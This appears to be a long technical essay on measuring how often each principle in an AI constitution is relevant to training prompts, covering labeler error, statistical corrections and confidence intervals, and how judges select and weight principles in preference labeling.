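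He and colleagues then told the models how to read the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from the ways courts interpret statutes, such as reading a text narrowly or by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was usually at or near its highest without these instructions. Rewriting the rules also reduced disagreement. Some of the benefit seems to carry over to broad principles, though not every strategy helped every rule.

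A definition of relevance has to settle different questions from a harm policy. The definition for principle 14, on accessibility, could include prompts in which the user mentions a disability or an assistive device and exclude figurative uses of "blind". For honesty, the developer would first have to choose between the applicability and difference definitions of relevance.

Even a 300-line definition leaves some cases open. Berlin and Swanda sampled the remaining disagreements between the strongest models and found that most were ambiguous cases, with each model citing a different passage of the same document. Smaller models had more trouble. GPT-5.4 nano was the one that flagged the conversation in 93 percent of its disagreements with Opus, often because it matched harmful words and ignored the exclusions that followed them.

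### Agreement on the wrong answer

A definition can also make labelers agree on a mistake. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. When tested against human labels on HarmBench, it missed 65 percent of the harassing requests. Of the 26 requests it missed, 17 asked for defamatory lies about named politicians, and all four human labelers had marked 23 as harassment. Models that followed the document faithfully would have missed the same requests, so they would have looked very consistent with one another. After several revisions, the document still missed 48 percent of the harassing requests.

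Models share errors without a faulty document as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. If $n$ judges have errors with average correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, which gives 3.5 for their ten. Three judges with the same correlation would count as about two. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer, so choosing the best models for a labeling panel doesn't solve the problem.

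Some shared errors may come from hard items rather than from the models' common training. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one language test, 8 in another and 4 in a third, where fewer than one would be expected if the models erred independently. According to the paper, differences in item difficulty could produce the same pattern.

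Why models make the same error matters little for an activation rate. Suppose every model reads a principle against flattery literally and marks it irrelevant when a user asks for an opinion on a short story, because the user didn't ask for praise. The models would agree perfectly, but the measured rate would be too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists literal reading among several possible reasons why its judges agreed with one another more than with human labels, but its data can't distinguish between these reasons. A sample of careful human labels might reveal an error that all the models make, but adding more models that make it won't. A developer needs such a sample anyway to correct the rate for labeler error.

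### A word count that missed the change in behavior

A keyword search has no noise, since it always gives the same result for the same text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows that this consistency guarantees little. The paper describes a tool in which a language model drafts hazard analyses, which engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm. The tool's constitution, which is included in the model's prompt and isn't used for training, has 21 principles about the analysis and 8 about governance, such as logging every call to the model. A program searches each finished analysis for words associated with each principle and counts how many principles it finds.

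The researchers had the tool analyze its own design under five constitutions of different strength. It found 6 of the 8 governance principles with no constitution and 3 with the full constitution. Over three runs, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0, respectively.

Results for the other 21 principles were just as unhelpful. The program found 14 of them when the model had no constitution and 12 when the model had all 21 in its prompt. Yet those same principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe analyses, an effect the word count missed.

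In an earlier run, coverage had jumped to its maximum under the strongest constitution, but the jump disappeared when the researchers fixed the random seed and set the temperature to 0. They also had a model judge which principles appeared in the analyses. The model's judgments agreed only moderately with the program's (kappa = 0.39), but they also showed no increase in coverage of the governance principles under a stronger constitution.

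This is partly because any analysis of an AI tool is likely to mention things like logging, whatever the prompt. Longer analyses also give a word search more text to match, and those written without a constitution listed 144 unsafe actions, against 96 with the full one. When the researchers expanded a 66-word description of the tool to 490 words without adding any components, the count of governance principles rose from 4 to all 8.

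A keyword-based activation rate has the same weakness, because a set of long prompts will match more word lists than a set of short prompts on the same subjects. Tetteh and colleagues partly fixed the problem by dividing by the number of unsafe actions listed, which narrowed the gap from 6 versus 3 to 4.2 versus 3.1 per 100.

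## How accurately can a small activation rate be measured?

Suppose a principle is relevant to 500 of the 100,000 prompts in a training set, a rate of 0.5 percent. If a model labels about 98 percent of the prompts correctly, the measured rate can be nearly five times the true rate.

### How false flags swamp a rare principle

A labeler's sensitivity is the share of relevant prompts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of irrelevant prompts that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a principle is relevant to 500 of 100,000 prompts, and the labeler has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. It flags 450 of the relevant prompts, but it also flags 2 percent of the 99,500 irrelevant ones, or 1,990. The total is 2,440 flags, so the measured rate is 2.4 percent when the true rate is 0.5 percent, and only 18 percent of the flags are correct.

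With $\theta$ as the true rate, $Se$ as sensitivity and $Sp$ as specificity, the observed rate is

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

For a rare principle, the second term is close to $1-Sp$ whatever the true rate is. This labeler would report a rate of 2.0 percent for a principle relevant to no prompts and 2.1 percent for one with a true rate of 0.1 percent. If its specificity for another principle were 97 percent, the reported rate for that principle would be at least 3 percent. The order of principles at the low end of a coverage histogram may therefore mostly reflect how often the labeler wrongly marks each one as relevant.

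Pinterest has the same problem when it uses models to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out that if 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of its flags are false. They tune their labeling prompts mainly to reduce false flags, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

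Suppose 500 of 100,000 prompts are relevant. A stricter labeler with 70 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity would flag 350 of the relevant prompts and about 100 irrelevant ones. The measured rate would be 0.45 percent, close to the true rate of 0.5 percent, even though the labeler misses 30 percent of the relevant prompts.

### Correcting for labeler error

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests:

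$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, the corrected rate is $(0.0244 - 0.02)/0.88$, or exactly 0.5 percent. But the auditor has to know the specificity. If the auditor believes it is 97.5 percent instead of 98, the corrected rate is −0.07 percent, and at 98.5 percent it is 1.06 percent. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80 percent instead of 90 only moves the estimate to 0.56 percent.

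*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that negative estimates are common with this method. An auditor who rounded this estimate up to zero would report that the principle never applies, although it applies to 500 prompts.

To estimate the error rates, people have to label some prompts themselves. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate when the machine labels $n$ prompts and people supply $m$ relevant and $r$ irrelevant ones:

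$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{Se(1-Se)\,\theta^2}{m} + \frac{Sp(1-Sp)(1-\theta)^2}{r}\right]$$

With 100,000 machine labels, 100 relevant prompts and 1,000 irrelevant ones, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.50 percentage points, as large as the rate. Nearly 99 percent of the variance comes from the last term, so labeling more prompts by machine would barely reduce the standard error. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) makes the general point that enlarging the studies of a test's errors can help more than enlarging the main survey.

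Estimating the corrected rate to within 0.25 percentage points would require checking about 15,600 irrelevant prompts by hand. Reading that many prompts and counting the relevant ones directly, without using the machine's labels, would give the rate to within about 0.11 percentage points.

In Edwards and colleagues' own example, the correction depends on very little data. Of 225 pregnant women given a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. The specificity came from a study with only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7 percent if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1 percent if two had.

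### When the error rates don't carry over

The denominator of the estimator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J before trusting a correction, because a small J magnifies every other error. This check is sensible but not sufficient for rare principles, since the correction in the example fails even though the labeler has a high J of 0.88.

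Fiedler also shows that error rates measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. An auditor should therefore not assume that specificity measured on red-team prompts holds for ordinary ones. Specificity will also differ between principles.

A labeler can also miss true cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that found only about a fifth of certain defects in conversations with AI agents, and reported none in one set. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people also check some of the conversations.

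### What zero hits can mean

An audit that covers only part of a prompt set has sampling error even if every label is correct. If a principle is relevant to a fraction $\theta$ of prompts, the chance of finding no relevant prompt among $n$ random ones is $(1-\theta)^n$. This falls to 5 percent when $\theta$ is about $3/n$. Finding no relevant prompts in a sample of 1,000 is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 0.3 percent, or 300 prompts in the full set of 100,000.

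By the same formula, if the activation rate is 0.1 percent, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37 percent chance of containing no relevant prompt. An auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

A count should come with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of samples. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small counts, as three of the rarer principles in the earlier invented histogram show when treated as a random sample:

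| Hits in 1,000 prompts | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 (medical advice) | 1.9% to 4.1% | 2.1% to 4.3% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| 3 (accessibility) | −0.04% to 0.64% | 0.10% to 0.88% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 0 (animal welfare) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |

(The upper limits in the last row are above 0.3 percent because these intervals allow for error on both sides.)

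*Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations of language models, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over those based on the normal approximation. Clopper–Pearson intervals never fall below their stated coverage but tend to be wider than necessary, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Wilson, Bayesian and Clopper–Pearson intervals are all acceptable for a rare principle.

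The bootstrap is unreliable when a sample has no hits. It draws many new samples from the original one and measures how much the result varies. If the original has no hits, the new samples have none either, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested interval methods in simulations and warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

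### Seventy-five principles at once

If an auditor calculates a 95 percent interval for each of 75 principles, about four of the intervals will miss the true rate. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be 98 percent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the 75 principles and gives each a 99.93 percent interval. When a principle has zero hits, its upper limit rises from about $3/n$ to $7.3/n$, so an auditor needs about 2,400 prompts instead of 1,000 to rule out a rate above 0.3 percent. The correction is valid even though the principles are measured on the same prompts, but this overlap can make it stricter than necessary.

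Sampling error matters most when the auditor singles out principles based on their measured rates. Suppose 20 principles all have a true rate of 0.2 percent. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, each has a 14 percent chance of no hits, so two or three of them will probably look untrained. A developer who wrote new prompts for only those principles would be responding to chance. Checking those principles on a fresh sample avoids this.

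### Checking flagged and unflagged prompts separately

In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, people would find about five relevant ones. They find far more if they concentrate on the flags. They check one random sample of flagged prompts and another of unflagged prompts, and weight each result by the size of its group:

$$\hat\theta = p\,v + (1-p)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the share of checked flagged prompts that are relevant, and $u$ is the same share among checked unflagged prompts. In the example, $v$ is 18.4 percent and $u$ is about 0.05 percent. The estimate doesn't require separate figures for sensitivity or specificity, and false flags add reading time but don't bias the result.

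Berlin and Swanda used this design, and their 57-fold improvement for harassing intent may be much too high. The low disagreement rate under the long definition depends on finding no disagreements among the 1,000 probably harmless conversations. Their interval of ± 0.3 per 1,000 leaves out the uncertainty in that zero, because it comes from a bootstrap within each group, and resampling a group with no disagreements always gives zero. By the $3/n$ rule, this group could raise the rate by as much as 3 per 1,000, and the improvement could then be closer to sevenfold.

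An auditor can also give every prompt its own chance of selection, based on a model's score, instead of using two groups, and then divide each result by that chance. At Pinterest, this raised the share of violating items in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11. But when Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power in a simulation, the interval became 2.9 times wider than with the plain scores, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection dominated the estimate.

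Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found a worse problem in data on credit card fraud, where 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, three methods that used a model's predictions to choose what to label produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true rate only 63 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for uniform sampling. The model gave 39 of the frauds less than a 1 percent chance of being fraud, and the researchers suspect that these confident mistakes made the problem worse. A sample that missed these cases would give too low an estimate and too narrow an interval. The equivalent in an audit of principles is a relevant prompt that the labeler confidently marks as irrelevant.

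### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. People label a random sample that the machine has also labeled. The auditor then subtracts the machine's average error on that sample from its overall rate:

$$\hat\theta = \text{machine rate on all prompts} - (\text{machine rate} - \text{human rate on the sample})$$

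Suppose people mark 5 of 1,000 prompts as relevant, while the machine flags 24 of the same 1,000. The machine's rate on this sample is 1.9 points too high, so the auditor subtracts 1.9 from 2.4 and gets 0.5 percent. This estimate is correct on average, whatever errors the machine makes.

For a rare principle, though, prediction-powered inference can be worse than ignoring the machine labels. The sample will contain about 20 false flags, and that number varies by four or five from sample to sample. The principle is relevant to only about four or five prompts in the sample, so the variation is about as large as the count being measured. A refined version, PPI++, reduces this noise by giving the machine labels less weight, which would be about 0.18 here.

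The table shows each method's standard error, in percentage points, for a true rate of 0.5 percent with 100,000 machine labels and 1,000 human labels available. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the variance formulas used for every row except the last.

| Method | Labeler with 90% sensitivity, 98% specificity | Labeler with 70% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity |
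| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| PPI++ | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 250 flagged and 750 unflagged, reweighted | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With the first labeler, PPI++ barely improves on the human labels alone, as Arawjo's rule of thumb predicts. Under that rule, machine labels are worth using when their squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.16 for the first labeler and 0.54 for the stricter one.

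In the last row, the first labeler does better. People remove its false flags by hand, so the only remaining errors are the relevant prompts it missed, and it misses fewer. A developer who plans to check the flags should therefore choose a sensitive labeler, while one who will report the raw rate needs a specific one. The last row is also somewhat optimistic, because 750 unflagged prompts will usually contain no missed cases, and the standard error is then a poor guide to how many there could be among the rest of the unflagged prompts.

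### An audit of one rare principle

Suppose a developer wants to know whether at least 300 of the 100,000 prompts are relevant to the public constitution's principle 14, on accessibility. (How many prompts a principle needs for training to work is a separate question.)

The auditor first defines relevance and tests the labeler's instructions on a few hundred prompts, which don't count toward the result. The labeler then reads the whole set, using about 20 million tokens at 200 tokens per call, and flags 2,440 prompts.

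Next, people check 400 randomly chosen flags and find 74 relevant prompts, or 18.5 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval is 15.0 to 22.6 percent, so between 366 and 551 of all the flagged prompts are relevant. The answer is already yes, since missed prompts can only add to the total. Even the wider interval for 75 principles has a lower limit of about 310. If people had instead checked 400 prompts chosen at random without using the flags, they would have found about two relevant ones, and the total could be anywhere from 60 to 1,800.

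If the developer needed 1,000 relevant prompts instead, the auditor would also have to show that the labeler hadn't missed hundreds. People would then check 3,000 unflagged prompts. Suppose they find two relevant ones:

| Group | Prompts | Checked by people | Found relevant | Relevant in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 2,440 | 400 | 74 | 451 (366 to 551) |
| Unflagged | 97,560 | 3,000 | 2 | 65 (8 to 235) |

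The estimated total is 516 prompts, or 0.52 percent. An auditor can get a conservative interval for the total by calculating a 97.5 percent interval for each group and adding the limits. This gives about 360 to 830 prompts, so the principle falls short of 1,000. A random sample of 3,400 prompts would have given about 290 to 800, so the machine labels hardly help in setting an upper limit. They are useful for showing with little effort that a principle has enough prompts.

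A second person should check every unflagged prompt that the first reader marks as relevant, because each one stands for about 33 others. If the first reader marks one irrelevant prompt in 1,000 as relevant, the resulting three errors among the 3,000 unflagged prompts would add nearly 100 prompts to the estimate.

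## How does relevance turn into a training signal?

A principle that is relevant to 400 of 100,000 prompts may decide only two or three preference labels. Relevance is only the first of several conditions for deciding a label, and because one principle is drawn at random for each comparison, the judge rarely gets the relevant one.

### From prompt to label

Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip by wheelchair, which makes principle 14 of the public constitution, on accessibility, relevant. The model writes two answers. The principle can favor one only if they differ on accessibility, for instance if only one mentions step-free stations. For the principle to affect the training signal, the judge must also be given this principle rather than, say, one about privacy, and must choose the answer it favors even if the other is better written.

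The expected number of labels that a principle decides is therefore a product:

$$E = N \times r \times d \times s \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $r$ is the principle's activation rate by topic. The share of relevant pairs whose answers differ on the principle is $d$. Of those pairs, $s$ is the share in which the judge is shown the principle, and $f$ is the share of these in which the judge follows it.

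Take 100,000 comparisons, a constitution of 50 principles drawn one at a time, an activation rate of 0.4 percent, and answers that differ in 30 percent of relevant cases. There are 400 relevant prompts, and 120 of them produce answers that differ. The judge sees the principle for one in 50 of these, which leaves 2.4 informative comparisons. If it always saw the relevant principle, there would be 120. (Both figures assume that the judge always follows the principle. How many informative comparisons are enough is the subject of the next section.)

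With an average of 2.4 informative comparisons, there is also a 9 percent chance of getting none. The judge uses the principle in about 2,000 comparisons, but nearly all of them are on prompts unrelated to it. If all 2,000 had been on prompts written for the principle, 600 would have been informative.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, raised three of the factors. They wanted to discourage five traits in a model's answers, such as a stated desire for power. To raise $r$, they had a model write questions designed to bring out each trait. To raise $d$, they took the answers from a helpful model partway through its training, because a fully trained one gives less varied answers. They raised $s$ by writing four principles for each trait and drawing only from those four when judging answers to that trait's questions. If they had drawn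 from all 20 principles, each would have come up a fifth as often on the questions it was written for. The resulting preference model was much better at favoring answers without these traits than models trained on ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness data.

### Judging under an irrelevant principle

Of the 2,000 labels made under the accessibility principle, about 1,998 come from pairs in which the principle doesn't favor either answer. The judge should give each answer in those pairs a probability of 0.5. Suppose it instead gives the longer answer 0.55, and gives the more accessible answer 0.9 in the 2.4 informative comparisons. The distances from 0.5 then add up to about 100 in favor of longer answers and about 1 in favor of more accessible ones, although a log of the training run would list all 2,000 labels under accessibility.

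Judges' own preferences interfere with how they apply a stated criterion. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, took pairs of answers to everyday and creative requests. For each answer, they had GPT-4o write criteria that would favor it. GPT-4.1 then picked the answer that fitted the criteria 95.7 percent of the time when people had also preferred that answer, but 89.3 percent of the time when people had preferred the other. A wrong label cancels out a right one, so at 89.3 percent accuracy the net signal is about 79 percent of what a perfect judge would give.

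These criteria were written for the pairs being judged. An irrelevant principle gives the judge no reason to override its own preferences, so those preferences should interfere more. A 4-billion-parameter model that Jia and colleagues trained to follow stated criteria scored about 97 percent in both cases, so the interference may be avoidable.

The order of the answers can also determine the label when the criteria favor neither answer. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used simple tasks, such as addition, for which a program could compare two answers on five criteria. They gave six open models the results of these comparisons, but not the answers. When the criteria were evenly split between the two answers, four of the models sometimes picked a winner against instructions, which was always the answer listed first. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging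 the labels would cancel this effect.

When the answers were equal on all five criteria, all six models correctly said so for all 289 pairs. Judges may therefore handle an irrelevant principle well if they are allowed to call a tie, although these models didn't have to read any answers. The 2022 format doesn't allow ties. A developer could add a tie option and then drop the tied comparisons or set their labels to 0.5.

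An irrelevant principle can also make a judge worse than no principle at all. *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) compared models' 1-to-5 ratings of single answers with human ratings. When the judges had only a general question about how well the answer addressed the request, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-4o mini and 0.39 for Llama 3.1 70B. When they instead had one of six unrelated principles, picked at random, the correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.06. For two other judges, Mixtral and Prometheus 2, they fell by only 0.05 and 0.003. The principle may have had less influence on those two judges' ratings, which would limit the harm from an irrelevant principle but also make the judges less useful for training on a constitution.

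### Averaging over several principles

Developers can show principles to the judge in several ways, which the table applies to the same example. In the second and third rows, the judge considers each principle separately and the developer averages the results.

| What the judge sees | Informative comparisons that include the principle | The principle's weight in each label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random principle | 2.4 | All |
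| Five random principles, averaged | 12 | One fifth |
| All 50 principles, averaged | 120 | One fiftieth |
| All 50 principles in one prompt | 120 | Depends on the judge |
| The relevant principle, chosen without error | 120 | All |

In each of the first three rows, multiplying the two columns gives 2.4. Averaging doesn't strengthen a rare principle's signal, because a preference model normally learns by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For a label $t$ and a predicted probability $q$, this is

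$$L = -t\ln q - (1-t)\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is linear in $t$, so training on labels from randomly drawn principles has the same expected loss as training on their average. Averaging makes the labels less noisy, but 50 judgments per pair take about 50 times as much compute as one.

Suppose the judge gives the better answer a probability of 0.9 under the accessibility principle and 0.5 under each of the other 49 principles, which are irrelevant. The average is 0.508. If the judge instead gives that answer 0.49 under the irrelevant principles, perhaps because it is slightly longer, the average drops to 0.498 and the label favors the wrong answer, because 49 biases of one percentage point together outweigh the only relevant principle.

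Averaging works much better if the judge can mark a principle as not applicable and the developer excludes those judgments. If three principles apply to a pair, then each has a third of the weight.

Bai and colleagues found that varying the principles between comparisons made the preference model more robust than using the same one throughout. That is a good reason to use more than one wording. But many of their 16 principles were similar, so the result doesn't show that drawing principles at random works for a constitution in which most principles rarely apply.

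### The whole constitution at once

If the judge receives all 50 principles in one prompt, the relevant one is always included, but its weight depends on the judge. In the comparison by Clifford and colleagues, such a judge agreed with a majority vote of the same principles only 73 percent of the time (a kappa of about 0.47). Agreement rose to 78 percent after they refined the principles. Some of the disagreement may come from tied votes, which their majority rule always awarded to the first answer.

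According to Clifford and colleagues, a judge given the whole list of principles can ignore some of them and settle conflicts by its own background preferences. So even if a principle favors the winning response, we can't safely assume that it determined the label.

A rare principle can also lose to more common ones. In some of Pan and colleagues' pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion. Pan and colleagues told the judges to call such pairs undetermined and not to decide by majority. The six open models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of these conflicts. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer when the order of the two was switched, and it was always the one that was better on more criteria. If a judge counts criteria this way, an accessibility principle will lose whenever warmth and detail both favor the other answer.

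Newer judges do better when they are told how to handle conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol read the answers itself and judged 200 conflicts in both orders. It picked no winners when told to call conflicts undetermined. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it picked a winner 44 percent of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. A constitution that lists 50 principles without ranking them also leaves the trade-offs open.

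Irrelevant criteria are another problem. When Jia and colleagues added them to the cases where people had preferred the other answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3 to 82.2 percent. In a 50-principle constitution, most principles will be irrelevant to most prompts.

A shorter random list is a compromise. Bell and colleagues paired each training prompt with 8 to 15 principles from a pool of 125, so each principle was listed for about 9 percent of prompts, compared with 0.8 percent when one principle is drawn per prompt. Their model beat one trained with their replication of the 2022 method in about 77 percent of comparisons on principles that neither model had seen in training. But their model also critiques and revises each answer before giving it, so the result doesn't show how much listing more principles helped.

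### Choosing principles to fit the prompt

A developer who has labeled the prompts can use the labels to decide which principle the judge sees. The labels don't have to be very accurate. Suppose the labeler finds 90 percent of the relevant prompts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The judge then uses the accessibility principle on 360 relevant prompts and 1,992 irrelevant ones. With random draws, it would use the principle on 8 relevant prompts and the same number of irrelevant ones. The number of informative comparisons rises from 2.4 to 108 if the judge considers every principle flagged for a prompt, not just one.

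There is some evidence that fitting the principle to the prompt improves judgments. Li and colleagues' Rule Adapter, which picks rules on which the two answers differ, led to better safety scores than random rules. Zhan and colleagues had one model write new principles for each prompt and a second model criticize them until they were good enough. This raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.47 for GPT-4o mini and 0.48 for Llama 3.1 70B. Rubrics written by people for each task raised it further, to 0.55 and 0.56.

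They also used such principles to write answers for fine-tuning. Across six models and two datasets, models trained on these answers scored on average 2.6 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, than models trained on answers written under six fixed principles. Scores on the other benchmarks differed little. However, principles that a model invents for each prompt are not a constitution that the public or a company has agreed on.

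Contextual constitutional AI keeps the constitution fixed and changes only how principles are drawn from it. The method was motivated by cases like a request for advice on stealing an iPhone from an Apple store, for which the random draw produced a principle about misogyny. The model's critique suggested that creating a "distraction" might mean using a woman as bait. The revised answer was free of gender bias but still explained how to steal the phone, and under the 2022 method it would have become training data.

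The author reduced the 16 critique principles from 2022 to 13 attributes, such as "harmful", "illegal" and "age-inappropriate". For each answer, the model listed up to three attributes that the answer showed, or none. The odds of drawing principle $p$ were then

$$\text{odds}(p) = |C_p| \times \ln\frac{13}{|M_p|} \times \max_{a \in C_p} \ln\frac{16}{n_a}$$

where $M_p$ is the set of attributes the principle covers, $C_p$ is the set of those that the model listed, and $n_a$ is the number of principles covering attribute $a$. The logarithms keep broad principles from crowding out narrow ones. For the theft request, the model listed "harmful", "unethical" and "illegal". A principle covering harmful, unethical and socially biased content would have odds of about 3.4. A principle with a single attribute that no other principle covers would have odds of 7.1 when the model lists that attribute.

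The experiment, a course project with little funding, used Mistral-7B and 3,000 red-team prompts for each of two training stages. The model listed no attributes for about 60 percent of the answers. One version discarded those answers, while another kept them and drew a principle at random. The table compares both versions with the ordinary method of drawing principles at random. MT-Bench measures helpfulness out of 10. The last two columns show how many of 10 harmful requests the model resisted.

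| Model | MT-Bench | Plain request | With a jailbreak prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 6.62 | 6 | 2 |
| Random principle | 6.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Fitted principle, other answers discarded | 5.81 | 10 | 4 |
| Fitted principle, random if none fitted | 6.15 | 10 | 10 |

The version that discarded answers did worst against the jailbreak, but it also had only about 40 percent as much red-team data. Comparing the second and fourth rows is fairer because they had equal amounts of data. The 0.14-point gain in helpfulness could easily be chance, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions. The author read and judged the answers to the harmful requests after failing to get reliable verdicts from a model.

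This was also a weak test of the idea. Half of the 16 principles covered the attribute "harmful", so a randomly drawn principle often fitted anyway. The author used the principles only to revise answers, then trained on pairs of original and revised answers. No judge compared two answers under a fitted principle. A better test would use a constitution with many rare principles and measure each one separately.

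### When principles share the credit

A preference model can learn to favor accessible answers without being trained on any labels from the accessibility principle. Suppose the constitution also has a principle favoring clear answers, which is relevant to 60 percent of prompts, and that answers differ in clarity for 30 percent of those prompts. Random draws then give 360 informative comparisons for clarity. Clear answers are often more accessible too, so the preference model will probably score many accessible answers higher, and very little of that will be due to the 2.4 comparisons for accessibility.

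Kundu and colleagues also trained a preference model with a constitution whose only principle was a very general one, to do what is best for humanity. This model discouraged the five traits nearly as well as the model trained on principles written for them, so a model's good behavior on power-seeking questions doesn't show that a principle about power-seeking caused it. The researchers still found that detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms.

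Principles often share credit because they are near-duplicates. When Clifford and colleagues selected refined principles by their individual scores, five of the first ten on one list were about giving specific or concrete details. Lists chosen this way predicted human choices about as well as lists chosen for variety. Deleting one of the five would probably change very few labels, even if concrete detail decided many of them.

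Duplicates can also be useful. In their work on inverse constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues suspected that repeating a principle strengthens it, especially when it conflicts with the judge's own preferences. With random draws, adding four rewordings of the accessibility principle to the list of 50 would raise the number of informative comparisons for that principle from 2.4 to about 11. The number of times it is drawn for prompts where it is irrelevant would increase by the same factor.

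### Removing a principle and relabeling

A developer can measure what a principle contributes by deleting it and running the judge again, but if every pair is relabeled, random changes will hide the effect of a rare principle. If two identical runs of the judge differ on 5 percent of labels, about 5,000 of 100,000 labels will change by chance, while deleting the accessibility principle can affect at most the 120 pairs where it is relevant. The developer should relabel only those 120 pairs, where about six labels would change by chance, and rerun the judge on them with the full list of principles to measure the noise.

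If few labels change, the judge may have ignored the principle, or something else may favor the same answers. Removing the suspected partner as well can separate these explanations. In this invented example, the judge sees the whole list at once:

| Principles given to the judge | Pairs out of 120 in which the more accessible answer wins |
| --- | --- |
| All 50 | 96 |
| All except accessibility | 94 |
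| All except clarity | 95 |
| All except accessibility and clarity | 60 |

Removing either principle alone barely changes the number of wins, so a developer who tested them one at a time might delete both. Together they account for 36 wins. Accessibility adds 2 wins when clarity is on the list and 35 when it isn't. The average, 18.5, is its Shapley value, or share of the credit. Clarity's is 17.5. If the last row had been 90 instead of 60, most of the credit would belong to other principles or to the judge's own preferences.

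Relabeling shows which labels a principle changes, but not what the preference model learns from labels on other pairs. To measure that, the developer has to train a second preference model on labels made without the accessibility principle and compare the two models on new pairs. *C3AI* (2025) describes a similar check for finished models. The researchers trained two models on different sets of principles, and a judge compared each one with the original model under each of 58 Anthropic principles.

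Test pairs are most useful when accessibility and clarity favor different answers. For example, a table may be the clearest way for most people to compare train times, but a blind user may find a plain list easier to follow with a screen reader. A preference model that learned about accessibility only through clarity would probably score the table higher.

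## How often must a principle be relevant before training changes behavior?

No published experiment appears to have varied how often one principle is relevant during AI feedback training and then measured how well the model follows that principle. So nobody yet knows whether an activation rate of 0.1 percent is too low or 2 percent is enough. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied something else, such as the number of principles or the share of safety examples. Most used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and only a few trained on comparisons between two answers.

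### A constitution cut from 58 principles to 15

The experiment in *C3AI*, which used preferences, comes closest to answering this question, although it had a different purpose. *C3AI* trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. For one copy, it drew principles at random from an Anthropic constitution of 58, and for the other, from a subset of 15 chosen to be stable and not redundant. With one principle per conversation, each of the 58 would be used to label about 194 conversations, and each of the 15 about 749. The second copy therefore got nearly four times as many labels from each principle in the subset, and none from the other 43.

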